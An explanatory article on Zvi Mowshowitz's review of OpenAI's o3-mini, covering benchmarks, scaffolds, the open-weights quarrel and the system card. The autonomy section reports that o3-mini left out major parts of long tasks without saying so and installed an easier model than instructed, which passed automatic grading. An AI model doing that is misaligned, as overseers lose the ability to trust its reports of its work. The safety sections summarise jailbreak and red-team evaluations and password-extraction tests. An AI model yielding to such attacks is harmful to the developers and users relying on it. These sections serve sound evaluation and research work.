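# Zvi Mowshowitz's "o3-mini Early Days" review (February 2025)

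## What was the review, and what had OpenAI released?

o3-mini is a small, cheap language model that OpenAI released on Friday 31 January 2025 and aimed mainly at mathematics, science and programming. A few days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, published a long post about it, *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*. Much stronger models have since replaced o3-mini, so its scores, and most of the advice in the post, belong to the history of early 2025.

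Mowshowitz publishes a weekly roundup of AI news, and a separate post when a laboratory releases a model he thinks important. In these model posts, he collects reactions from researchers, programmers and other users on social media, quotes the developer's announcement and safety report at length, and comments between the quotations. He had used this method for OpenAI's preview of the larger o3 model in *o3 oh my*, and he used it again when the full o3 came out, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, where he introduced his advice with "After reading everyone's reactions". His reviews therefore contain fairly little of his own testing and consist mostly of the developer's figures, other people's first impressions, and his judgement of both. The first impressions of o3-mini came from people who had used it for a weekend, and Mowshowitz admitted the haste, writing, "Normally I'd wait longer to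 get more reactions".

Mowshowitz most likely published the review on Monday 3 February. In it, he mentions that OpenAI launched another product "on a Sunday night", which was 2 February, and promises to cover it properly "later in the week". His roundup for that week, *AI #102*, lists the o3-mini review first of three separate posts. The review has different titles on Substack and on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Mowshowitz also posts his newsletter. The Substack title includes "AMA", short for "ask me anything", which refers to a public question session that OpenAI staff held on Reddit on release day. The LessWrong title is just *o3-mini Early Days*, although that version also covers the Reddit session.

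### The order of events

OpenAI first showed o3 and o3-mini on 20 December 2024, the last of twelve days of product announcements (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). The public could not use either model yet, and OpenAI said only that it planned to release them early in the new year.

In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a competing model. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run or modify it without asking DeepSeek. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) reports that R1 set off a broad fall in AI stocks and raised doubts about whether OpenAI's models were worth their cost. It also cites a Wired report that OpenAI brought o3-mini's release forward in response. AI News' *o3-mini is all you need* (2025) says OpenAI had planned the release before the excitement over R1. These accounts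 conflict less than they seem to, because given what OpenAI had said in December, R1 could hardly have moved the date by more than some weeks. AI News considered OpenAI's real response to R1 to be lower prices and a promise to let users see more of its model's reasoning.

o3-mini came out on the Friday, and the Reddit session followed that afternoon. On Sunday 2 February the company launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for many minutes and then writes a report, as OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) records. Deep Research runs on an early version of the full o3, not on o3-mini, a point Mowshowitz stressed in his follow-up that week, *We're in Deep Research*. By the time he reviewed the small model, then, subscribers to OpenAI's $200-a-month Pro plan were already using its larger sibling.

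### Reasoning models and the terms that go with them

An ordinary chatbot starts answering at once, while a reasoning model first works through the problem in a long written chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 brought reasoning models to the public in 2024. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, calls them "Reasoners" in One Useful Thing's *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research*, and treats Deep Research as the meeting of two lines of development, Reasoners and autonomous agents.

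Developers get the behaviour through reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published its full method, but the general idea is simple. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check. Training then makes the chains of thought that led to right answers more likely, and the others less likely. After enough rounds, the model learns useful habits, such as splitting a problem into parts or dropping an approach that fails. Checking is easiest in mathematics and programming, which helps explain why these models improved fastest there.

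A longer chain of thought usually gives better answers, but it takes more time and costs more. The *reasoning effort* setting controls this tradeoff. o3-mini has three levels (low, medium and high), and "o3-mini-high" is the same model set to high. A test score for o3-mini therefore means little without the effort level.

A *system card* is the report a developer publishes at release to describe a model's safety tests and risk ratings.

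*Pass@1* is the share of problems that a model solves on a single attempt, and *pass@8* is the share that it solves at least once in eight attempts. If a model has probability *p* of solving a given problem, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3-mini-high had a pass@1 of 9.2% and a pass@8 of 20%. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, its pass@8 would have been about 54%. The actual figure was much lower because the model could solve a minority of the problems fairly often and had almost no chance on the rest.

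A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and repeated attempts at a task. It can affect results as much as the model does. OpenAI (2025) reported two results for o3-mini at high effort on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. The same model scored 39% with Agentless, a scaffold that anyone can download, and 61% with an internal scaffold that gave it tools.

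### What o3-mini could and could not do

OpenAI offered the model in two places. One was the API, the interface through which other software calls a model, though at first only selected developers in the higher usage tiers had access. The main news for developers was that the model had features missing from o1-mini, OpenAI's earlier small reasoning model. With *function calling*, the model can output a request for the developer's program to run a function, such as a database lookup, and then use the result. *Structured Outputs* force the reply into a fixed data format that other software can read. *Developer messages* let developers give the model standing instructions. All three features matter mostly to people who build agents and other products on top of a model.

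On launch day, o3-mini replaced o1-mini in ChatGPT for Plus, Team and Pro subscribers, with Enterprise customers to follow in February. Plus and Team subscribers could send 150 messages a day, up from 50 with o1-mini, and Pro subscribers had no limit. All paying users could also choose o3-mini-high. Mowshowitz says Plus subscribers were limited to 50 messages a week with it, which he thought was enough for the most valuable questions but easy to use up. Free users could try o3-mini by pressing a "Reason" button. It was the first reasoning model available to them in ChatGPT, which was probably the biggest change for most ChatGPT users.

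Mowshowitz mistakenly describes the 150 daily messages as messages to "o3-mini-low". According to OpenAI, ChatGPT runs o3-mini at medium effort. A reader who looked up the test results for low effort would have underrated the ordinary version, by 17 points on the AIME mathematics competition.

Unlike o1, o3-mini could search the web and link to what it found, although OpenAI called the feature an early prototype. Search mattered more than usual because o3-mini's training data stopped in October 2023, more than a year before its release. OpenAI had just moved the cutoff of GPT-4o, its standard chat model, to June 2024. OpenAI also acknowledged that o1 had broader general knowledge than o3-mini.

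o3-mini could not take images as input, so OpenAI told developers to keep using o1 for visual work. Nor could ChatGPT users attach files to their questions. Mowshowitz called this "a huge handicap" and pointed out the oddity of a model that could browse the web at length but could not accept a PDF. He was still complaining about it in his roundup at the end of the week, next to a user's report that o3-mini-high was an excellent companion for reading technical papers, provided one pasted the text in by hand.

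### What the post contains

The review has eight parts. Mowshowitz starts with the features and access limits, then covers the Reddit session, with a separate part on one remark that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made there. The longest part goes through the system card test by test. He summarizes the card as describing a faster and cheaper o1 "with some advantages and some disadvantages", and worries more about Deep Research and the full o3 than about o3-mini. The next two parts cover benchmarks, one for OpenAI's own numbers and one for tests by outsiders. He then quotes early users and closes with a list of which model to use for which kind of question. He leaves almost all discussion of Deep Research for the later post.

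### The Reddit session and the quarrel over open weights

Altman and five colleagues answered questions on Reddit for an hour, and much of what they said was about upcoming products. They said the full o3 would arrive in "more than a few weeks, less than a few months", which Mowshowitz took to mean about a month; OpenAI released it in mid-April. They also promised to show more of o3-mini's chain of thought. OpenAI had hidden most of this text because rivals could train their own models on it, but R1 showed its reasoning openly and users liked that. OpenAI made the change within two weeks (Wiggers 2025, *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process*).

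Altman also wrote that he now found a "fast takeoff" more plausible than he had a couple of years earlier. The phrase means a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Mowshowitz urged him to write about this at length. He also complained that Altman did not take the idea seriously enough in another answer, which named faster scientific discovery as the main effect of human-level AI.

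Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism concerned open weights. Asked whether OpenAI would release some, Altman said that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here". He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. Mowshowitz called the answer "catastrophically bad". He argued that using the phrase amounts to telling people to side with whoever will hold power later, which doesn't show that a policy is right. Altman had also applied it to something OpenAI would have to keep doing, so he gave his critics a quotation and gained nothing. Mowshowitz did not object to releasing some older models, but he wrote that opening the leading ones would be existentially risky, ruin OpenAI's business and harm national security. He asserts these consequences in the post without arguing for them.

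Advocates of open weights argued, as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had in July 2024, that outside researchers can examine an open model and find its faults. They also argued that businesses can run it on their own machines, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier, and that openness keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. After R1's release, they could add that a strong reasoning model was already free to download, so OpenAI's secrecy no longer kept that level of ability from anyone. This is a good argument about models as strong as R1, but a much weaker answer to Mowshowitz, who objected to opening the most capable ones.

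In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The company compared both with o3-mini in its charts, and the smaller one, which can run on a good laptop, scored about as well. Roughly six months after the review, OpenAI was giving away something close to the model Mowshowitz had reviewed, while keeping its best models closed. This is close to the policy he had said OpenAI could follow, "a little of that, as a treat, when the coast is clear".

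## How did o3-mini score against o1 and DeepSeek-R1?

At high effort, o3-mini scored slightly above o1 in OpenAI's tests of mathematics and science and clearly above it in competitive programming. The Decoder reported at the launch that it cost developers 93% less than o1. But several of the gaps in scores are too small to rank the models, and o3-mini had much less factual knowledge than either o1 or R1.

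### The official scores

OpenAI published its results as a series of large charts, which Mowshowitz condensed into a short list. The table below gives his figures and adds R1's scores from DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). All figures are percentages except the Codeforces ratings.

| Test | What it measures | o3-mini low | o3-mini medium | o3-mini high | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
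| AIME 2024 | 30 competition problems for strong American high-school students | 60.0 | 76.9 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at PhD level | 70.6 | 76.8 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces | Rating on problems from programming contests | 1831 | 2036 | 2130 | 1891 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real bugs in existing software | 40.8 | 42.9 | 49.3 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
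| LiveBench coding | Programming questions from a benchmark that changes its questions regularly | 61.8 | 72.3 | 84.6 | 67.4 | – |

R1 has no LiveBench score here because DeepSeek reported a different test with a similar name, LiveCodeBench.

OpenAI's claim that o3-mini at medium effort matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science is roughly right. The model came close to o1 on GPQA and beat it on Codeforces and LiveBench, but trailed it by about six points on both AIME and SWE-bench Verified. ChatGPT used medium effort by default, so most users had a model about level with o1 on these tests, and only subscribers who picked o3-mini-high had one that scored above it.

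o3-mini's AIME score at medium reasoning effort is uncertain. Mowshowitz lists 76.9, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team compares its models with competitors, lists 79.6. The report's GPQA and Codeforces figures for o3-mini match his, so one of the two AIME scores probably has two digits swapped. The difference amounts to less than one problem on the exam.

Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings. A contestant rated *d* points above another should finish ahead with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). By this formula, o3-mini-high would beat o1 about 80% of the time and R1 about 64% of the time. But o1's rating depends heavily on who measured it and when. OpenAI reported 1673 in September 2024 and 1891 in December, while DeepSeek's paper lists 2061. If o1 is rated 2061, o3-mini-high would beat it only about 60% of the time.

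OpenAI's own documents also give different GPQA scores for o3-mini. At launch, OpenAI reported 79.7% for o3-mini-high, just above o1's 78.0%. A chart it later published with its gpt-oss models shows o3-mini at 77.0%, and a copy of its results table in Ecosyste.ms' *simple-evals* lists o3-mini-high at 77.2%. Both later figures are just below o1's, so GPQA gives no good reason to rank either model first.

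LiveBench has a similar problem, but there the o1 score changed. When OpenAI released o1 to developers in December, OpenAI (2024) reported 76.6% for it on LiveBench coding, nine points above the figure in the o3-mini launch. The preview charts that Willison recorded that month also had o1 at 76.6%, ahead of o3-mini at medium effort. LiveBench may have changed its questions in between. Still, o3-mini at medium effort beats only the lower o1 score, while at high effort it beats both.

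OpenAI also had expert testers compare o3-mini's answers with those of o1-mini, but not with those of o1 or R1. The testers preferred o3-mini's answers 56% of the time, and 17% of its answers had a major error, compared with 28% of o1-mini's.

### How much a few points on the AIME mean

With 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points. The gap between 87.3 and 83.3 is therefore about one problem.

The two numbers probably don't measure the same thing, either. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, reports 83.3% as the model's majority-vote score, for which o1 attempted each problem 64 times and OpenAI graded the most common answer. On a single attempt o1 averaged 74.4%, and the December version averaged 79.2%. The o3-mini figure looks like a single-attempt average, because 87.3% of 30 problems is 26.2 problems, and a majority vote would normally give a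 whole number. If so, o3-mini's single-attempt lead over the December version is about eight points, or between two and three problems, and the review's list makes o3-mini look worse against o1 than it was.

Even eight points deserve caution on such a short exam, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same model scores differently from run to run. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated the AIME and GPQA many times with open-weight reasoning models. When they reran a test unchanged, averaging 64 attempts per problem, scores moved by at most 1.4 points. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, moved scores far more, and with some seeds a small model matched or beat a larger one. Describing the problems' diagrams differently could also change a score by up to 3.9 points, almost exactly the published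 gap between o3-mini-high and o1. On GPQA, changing the order of the options or the correct answer's position usually moved scores by more than five points.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found a similar result with nine models and 20 runs each. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points, and especially large on short tests such as the AIME. Both studies used much smaller models than o1, and scores should vary less for a model that solves most problems reliably.

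Averaging many runs removes most of this randomness, but the exam still has only 30 problems. If these are a sample from all the problems the examiners might have set, the score of a model with a true success rate of 85% has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 30), or about 6.5 points. The comparison between models is somewhat more precise than this suggests because they faced the same problems, but it's still not precise enough to take a four-point gap seriously.

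A newer exam gives a better comparison. High-school students sat the first part of AIME 2025 in February 2025, days after o3-mini came out, so none of the three models could have trained on it. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, gave each model four attempts at the 15 problems. *Control-R* (2025) reproduces the results:

- o3-mini-high answered correctly 48 times out of 60.
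- o1, at medium effort, answered correctly 47 times.
- o3-mini at medium effort answered correctly 44 times.
- R1 answered correctly 39 times.

o3-mini-high and o1 differed by one correct answer in 60. No model solved the last problem, and only o1 solved the one before it, once in four attempts. Four attempts is a small sample, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can give quite different results. But the Qwen team's results on all of AIME 2025 rank the models in the same order: 79.2% for o1, 74.8% for o3-mini at medium effort and 70.0% for R1.

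R1's lower place is the more informative result. R1 matched o3-mini at medium effort on AIME 2024, if 79.6% is the right figure, but fell behind it on the 2025 exam. One possible reason is that solutions to the 2024 exam were already online when DeepSeek trained R1, while o3-mini's training data stopped in October 2023, before that exam took place. The evidence is too thin to confirm this, and the 2025 problems may have suited R1 less well.

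The AIME no longer separates strong models. In a November 2026 comparison, *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists a dozen models, including one with only 27 billion parameters, that each solved 28 or 29 of 30 AIME problems.

### How tools and scaffolds changed the scores

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest example of how much a score can depend on the software around the model. Each task gives the model a real code repository and a description of a bug to patch, and hidden tests check whether the patch works. Human reviewers screened the 500 tasks for fairness, and OpenAI used the 477 that ran properly on its own systems.

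o3-mini has three different high-effort scores. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) reported 39% with Agentless (about 186 bugs fixed) and 61% with internal tools (about 291). The launch chart shows 49.3% (about 235), but OpenAI didn't name the scaffold behind that score in the launch post.

Agentless has a model follow a fixed procedure of finding the code that needs changing and then writing a patch. OpenAI allowed five tries per task and averaged the success rate over the tries that produced a patch. If none did, the task counted as failed. The internal scaffold let the model edit files and debug its work over many steps, and OpenAI averaged four tries per task. OpenAI used a slightly earlier version of o3-mini for the runs with the internal scaffold, but that version was close to the released model, so the scaffold probably accounts for nearly all of the 22-point difference.

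The choice of scaffold also decides how o3-mini compares with o1:

| Source of the o3-mini score | o3-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| System card, Agentless | 39% | 48% |
| Launch chart, high effort | 49.3% | 48.9% |
| System card, internal tools | 61% | not reported |

With the same public scaffold, Agentless, o1 scored nine points higher than o3-mini. In the launch chart, the two models were two tasks apart. Mowshowitz wrote that o3-mini with tools could reach 61%, "up from 48% for o1", but o1 had no tools in that comparison. He added that o3-mini dropped to about 40% without tools, so readers could see that the comparison was uneven. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which model was better with good tools.

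The launch post calls o3-mini OpenAI's "highest performing released model" on this test, but refers readers to the system card "as the source of truth" for further results. In the system card, o1 is ahead in the only comparison under equal conditions. The 61% also mattered because OpenAI partly based its rating of the model's autonomy risk on SWE-bench Verified.

R1's 49.2% doesn't establish how it ranks either, because DeepSeek ran that test itself. The company acknowledged that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take so long to run, and that R1 had improved little on its predecessor in that area.

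Tools made an even larger difference on FrontierMath. o3-mini-high scored 9.2% on a single attempt and 20% with eight, but when OpenAI prompted it to use Python, it solved over 32% on the first attempt, including more than 28% of the problems in the hardest tier, T3. More thinking helped only at the highest setting, since low and medium effort scored 5.5% and 5.8% on a single attempt and both reached 12.8% with eight. OpenAI called these figures provisional.

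Mowshowitz passed on a comment by the researcher Quintin Pope that the jump from 9.2% to 32% shows how well o3-mini understands the use of tools. That's plausible, but the kind of problem probably contributed too. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, and a program can sometimes find such an answer by searching through cases, without the full mathematical argument. The 9.2% score is therefore a better guide to the model's unaided reasoning than the 32% it scored with a computer.

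### Tests by outsiders

Mowshowitz reported two independent benchmarks after the first weekend. In one of them, Håvard Ihle's WeirdML, models write machine-learning programs for unusual tasks. Each model gets five tries and sees how its program performed after each one. o3-mini was clearly ahead of both o1 and R1 on the first try, but by the fifth it was level with R1 and slightly behind o1.

Ihle explained the difference mainly by reliability. Only 8% of o3-mini's programs failed to run, against 16% for o1 and 44% for Claude Sonnet, the Anthropic model many programmers preferred at the time. A high failure rate lowers a model's score much more when it has one attempt than when it has five. If failures were independent, a model that failed 44% of the time would fail five times in a row in fewer than 2% of cases. Extra rounds would therefore erase most of o3-mini's advantage even if it used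 feedback as well as its rivals did, and Ihle thought it used feedback much worse. He guessed that o1 was more intelligent and did better on the hardest tasks, but warned that he had little data.

The result suggests that o3-mini was a good choice for writing a short program quickly, and o1 for solving a hard problem when there was time to make corrections. It's also a reason not to trust single-attempt scores to predict performance on longer tasks.

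The second benchmark, AidanBench, asks open-ended questions and counts how many sensible and different answers a model can give before it starts repeating itself. o3-mini-high came first by a wide margin, the medium setting came second, and the low setting placed somewhat further down. Aidan McLaughlin, who created the benchmark, announced on 13 January that he had joined OpenAI, and he started there three days before the o3-mini release. Mowshowitz doesn't mention this. McLaughlin's job isn't evidence that the results are wrong, but it makes them weaker support for o3-mini than an outsider's results would be.

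Later in 2025 the Qwen team published a wider comparison, with o3-mini at medium effort. The team had an interest in making its own models look good, but little reason to favour one of these three over another. The three nearly tied on LiveCodeBench, where o3-mini scored 66.3%, R1 64.3% and o1 63.9%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, o3-mini led with 88.9%, against 81.0% for o1 and 78.7% for R1. It came last on LiveBench as a whole, which covers much more than coding, with 70.0% against 75.7% for o1 and 71.6% for R1. It was also last in creative writing, more than ten points behind R1.

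These results fit a model trained mainly on problems with checkable answers, since o3-mini did best on puzzles and code.

### General knowledge

The review's list of official benchmarks leaves out the tests on which o3-mini did worst. Mowshowitz mentions the weakness in one sentence, citing OpenAI, and gives no figures.

o3-mini scored lower than both o1 and R1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. The newsletter The Batch, in *Reasoning in High Gear*, reported that o3-mini-high scored 86.9% on MMLU against 92.3% for o1, and 13.8% on SimpleQA against 47%. GPT-4o also scored higher, at 88.7% and 39%. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 90.8% and 30.1%.

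On MMLU, o3-mini made about 70% more mistakes than o1, though the gap in their scores looks modest. The SimpleQA gap is much larger because a model can't use reasoning to recover a fact it never stored, such as the year a minor politician took office. Reasoning helps more on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where a model can rule out bad options.

Longer thinking doesn't help much with this kind of question. In *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public table of results, the full o3 scored 49.4% on SimpleQA at low effort and 48.6% at high effort. The full model's much better result suggests that o3-mini's problem was its size, since a small model can store fewer facts. OpenAI correctly said in its launch post that o3-mini beat o1-mini on general knowledge, but o1-mini was a weak comparison.

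o3-mini's weakness was larger outside English. OpenAI had MMLU professionally translated into 14 languages, and o3-mini scored below GPT-4o in every one. In the Qwen team's comparison, o3-mini at medium effort scored 75.1% on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, against 85.5% for o1 and 91.8% for R1.

Web search could make up for part of this in ChatGPT. A developer who called the model without search needed to put the relevant facts into the prompt.

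## What did the system card report, and did the review read it correctly?

OpenAI published o3-mini's system card on release day and rated the model a Medium risk overall, the highest rating at which the company's rules allowed a release. Mowshowitz read most of the card accurately, and he described one part of it more accurately than OpenAI did. But he understated how much better o3-mini resisted jailbreaks than GPT-4o, and he missed that one of the risk ratings was new.

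### The Preparedness Framework and the ratings

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In January 2025 it covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes the ability to gather resources and to speed up AI research. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. It could release a model only if the ratings with safety measures in place were all Medium or below, and could develop it further only if they were all High or below.

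OpenAI tested two versions of o3-mini. It trained the *pre-mitigation* version to help with any request, even a dangerous one, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. The *post-mitigation* version had the safety training used for release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and, as a precaution, gave both versions the same ratings.

| Category | Rating | Reason given by OpenAI |
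|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Medium | Its arguments were about as persuasive as human ones on the same topics, but no better than those of top writers |
| CBRN | Medium | It could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but non-experts would still lack the laboratory skills |
| Model autonomy | Medium | It could carry out well-specified coding tasks, but did poorly on tests closer to real AI research |
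| Cybersecurity | Low | It didn't advance the exploitation of real vulnerabilities enough for a Medium rating |

OpenAI considered the CBRN risk limited because those experts already know their field. It tested cybersecurity with exercises in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. Given 12 attempts at each exercise, o3-mini solved 61% of the high-school ones, 21% of the college ones and 21% of the professional ones.

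The persuasion rating relied partly on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had human evaluators score replies from people and from models, and o3-mini's beat the human ones roughly 80 to 90% of the time. Mowshowitz objected that this doesn't show how often anyone changes their mind. He was right, because the evaluators weren't the people who held the opinions. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) acknowledged that real persuasion campaigns also depend on personalization, distribution and repeated exposure, and said OpenAI was reconsidering its approach.

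### Refusals and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse. The table below shows OpenAI's main results on jailbreaks, factual errors and bias. A dash means the card has no figure for that model.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe answers (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.93 | – | 0.90 |
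| StrongReject: safe answers under the most effective jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.72 | – | 0.73 |
| Public jailbreak arena: successful attacks (lower is better) | 4.0% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| PersonQA: invented facts (lower is better) | – | 27.4% | – | 14.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions: correct answers (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions: correct answers (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

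Mowshowitz wrote that o3-mini matched o1-mini and GPT-4o on jailbreaks, refusals and performance in the arena. This is roughly true of the comparison with o1-mini and of the arena results. But o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on difficult harmful requests and scored almost twice as high on StrongReject. StrongReject is much harder than OpenAI's other jailbreak tests because it counts only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best for each forbidden request. The three models' scores matched mainly on tests too easy to separate them, such as those other jailbreak tests, where all three scored at least 0.95.

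He also left out o1's result in the arena, a public contest run by the company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against o3-mini nearly twice as often as against o1. Mowshowitz complained elsewhere that OpenAI should have compared o3-mini with o1 more often. This comparison would have supported his argument about cheap models, discussed below.

A skilled attacker can break a model even if attacks on it rarely succeed on average. Mowshowitz writes that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, broke o3-mini as soon as it came out, "as he always does".

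OpenAI also hired red teamers, people who try to get harmful answers from a model, to compare anonymous answers from o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one answer seemed unsafe. Raters preferred o3-mini to o1 on safety 50 to 52% of the time, which is a tie, and preferred both to GPT-4o at least 70% of the time. Mowshowitz reported the tie with o1 correctly.

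The safety training also made o3-mini refuse some harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the pre-mitigation version answered 99% and the released model 88%. On the questions about discrimination in nonsensical situations, the share fell from 100% to 48%.

Another set of tests checked whose instructions the model follows. OpenAI trained o3-mini to put the company's system messages above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. When these conflicted, o3-mini followed the higher-ranked one 73 to 76% of the time, slightly less often than o1. Mowshowitz called these scores "remarkably low", given that OpenAI had used *deliberative alignment*, a method that trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. He also gave developers good advice when he warned them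 not to put passwords in their prompts, since o3-mini failed to protect a password in 5% of tests when a user tried to trick it and in 11% when the trick was in a developer message.

### Invented facts and wrong guesses

PersonQA asks factual questions about people. o3-mini invented facts about half as often as o1-mini, but one reason seems to be that it often didn't answer. It got only 21.7% of the questions right. If its accuracy and hallucination rates are both percentages of all the questions, it left more than 60% of them unanswered, and about 41% of the answers it gave were wrong.

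The o3-mini card has no PersonQA result for o1, but OpenAI's Deep Research card does. In that card, o1 answered 55% of the questions correctly and invented answers to 20%. By the same calculation, about 27% of the answers o1 gave were wrong. o3-mini therefore invented fewer facts than o1 in total, but a larger share of its answers were wrong.

OpenAI also wrote that o3-mini did as well as GPT-4o or better, although its table lists the smaller GPT-4o mini instead. GPT-4o itself got 50% right and invented facts 30% of the time. Mowshowitz said only that hallucinations seemed to be improving "within the mini class", which was correct.

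BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain enough information to choose between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". o3-mini got 18% of these wrong, compared with 4% for o1, and when it picked a person, it avoided the stereotype only 12% of the time. OpenAI described the result as a slight decline from o1-mini on both kinds of question, but its table shows an improvement on the unambiguous ones, from 0.94 to 0.96. Mowshowitz correctly read the table as showing that o3-mini was better on unambiguous questions and "rather dramatically worse" on ambiguous ones.

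Mowshowitz worried less about bias than about overconfidence. A model that guesses what a situation means, and then reasons at length from that guess, could go wrong in many tasks that don't involve stereotypes. Later results partly support him. o4-mini, a small model OpenAI released in April 2025, also scored 0.82 on ambiguous questions, and OpenAI (2025) wrote in the joint card for o3 and o4-mini that its smaller reasoning models tend to do worse on them. But if o3-mini left most of PersonQA unanswered, it didn't guess at everything. The multiple-choice format of the bias questions may have encouraged it to pick a name.

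### A safety comparison with R1

OpenAI didn't test R1 in the card, but a Spanish university team with early access to o3-mini compared the two models. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) sent both models the same 1,260 unsafe prompts, which covered 14 subjects, from animal abuse to terrorism, and used six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers checked by hand every answer it marked as unsafe or uncertain.

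R1 gave 151 confirmed unsafe answers (12.0%), and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). R1's were also more detailed, while many of o3-mini's were borderline.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The team tested a beta version of o3-mini, and a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 because larger ones didn't fit their hardware. They didn't check the answers GPT-3.5 had marked safe, so they may have missed unsafe answers from either model. Most importantly, OpenAI's API rejected 565 of the prompts (44.8%), apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted these as safe. They therefore compared OpenAI's whole service with a bare model running on their own computer.

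The filter probably explains only part of the tenfold difference, so o3-mini was probably safer than this version of R1. o3-mini gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of the 695 prompts that got through. To match R1's total, it would have had to give unsafe answers to about 24% of the blocked prompts. That's possible, since the filter presumably caught the most blatant requests, but those are also the easiest to recognize and refuse.

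### The autonomy rating

o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for autonomy, as OpenAI stated even in the short web version of the card. The main reason was the model's 61% on SWE-bench Verified. Mowshowitz wrote that autonomy came out "Medium once again". He may have meant only that it was another Medium after CBRN and persuasion, but he never mentions that the rating was new. His readers could easily have thought that nothing had changed.

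The other evidence on autonomy was mixed. On a single attempt, o3-mini solved 92% of 18 coding problems from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers. But these problems take about an hour, and OpenAI warned that success on them doesn't necessarily carry over to research projects, which last a month to more than a year.

In a more realistic test, models had to reproduce changes that OpenAI employees had made to the company's internal code. Each model received the code from before the change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests checked the result. o3-mini scored 0%, the lowest of the models tested. Mowshowitz reported this and asked, "Do we need a new interview?"

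Mowshowitz left out OpenAI's suspicion that o3-mini got 0% because it followed instructions poorly and was confused about how to format tool calls. It kept calling a command-line tool that didn't exist when it should have used Python, even after repeated corrections. The failure was real, since an agent that can't use its tools is useless in practice, but it is weak evidence that o3-mini couldn't have written the code. A better scaffold or some extra training might have fixed the problem. The 0% is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than it appears in the review.

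Later results fit OpenAI's explanation. In April, o3 scored 44% on this test and o4-mini 39%, and OpenAI noted that both were better at following instructions and using tools. o4-mini's score also suggests that a small model could do the work, although o4-mini probably improved on o3-mini in other ways.

o3-mini also had trouble with longer tasks, such as setting up a server that runs another language model. It sometimes passed the automatic grader, but when OpenAI's staff read those attempts, they found that it had left out major parts without saying so. In several, it had installed an easier model than the one in the instructions. OpenAI didn't count these attempts as successes.

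Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for naming the versions of o3-mini it had tested. He wrote that for the o1 card, the company had run many tests on earlier and weaker versions without disclosing it, which he called "extremely irresponsible". This time OpenAI said it had used a near-final version for red teaming and two persuasion tests, and the final model for everything else. That statement isn't quite accurate, because the 61% on SWE-bench Verified also came from a non-final version. But OpenAI disclosed this next to the result, so the praise was fair.

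A few of Mowshowitz's figures differ from the card by one point. He gives 93% for the interview problems and 40% for SWE-bench Verified without tools, where the card has 92% and 39%. The programmer Willison (2025) noted on release day, in *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM*, that OpenAI had replaced the PDF with an updated version. Mowshowitz may have used the older one. The differences don't affect any of his conclusions.

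### Is a cheaper model less safe?

Mowshowitz argued that if o3-mini was about as capable as o1 and did equally well in red teaming, it was at least somewhat less safe, because it was faster and cheaper to use. Safety scores measure how often an attempt at misuse succeeds, but total harm also depends on how many attempts people can afford.

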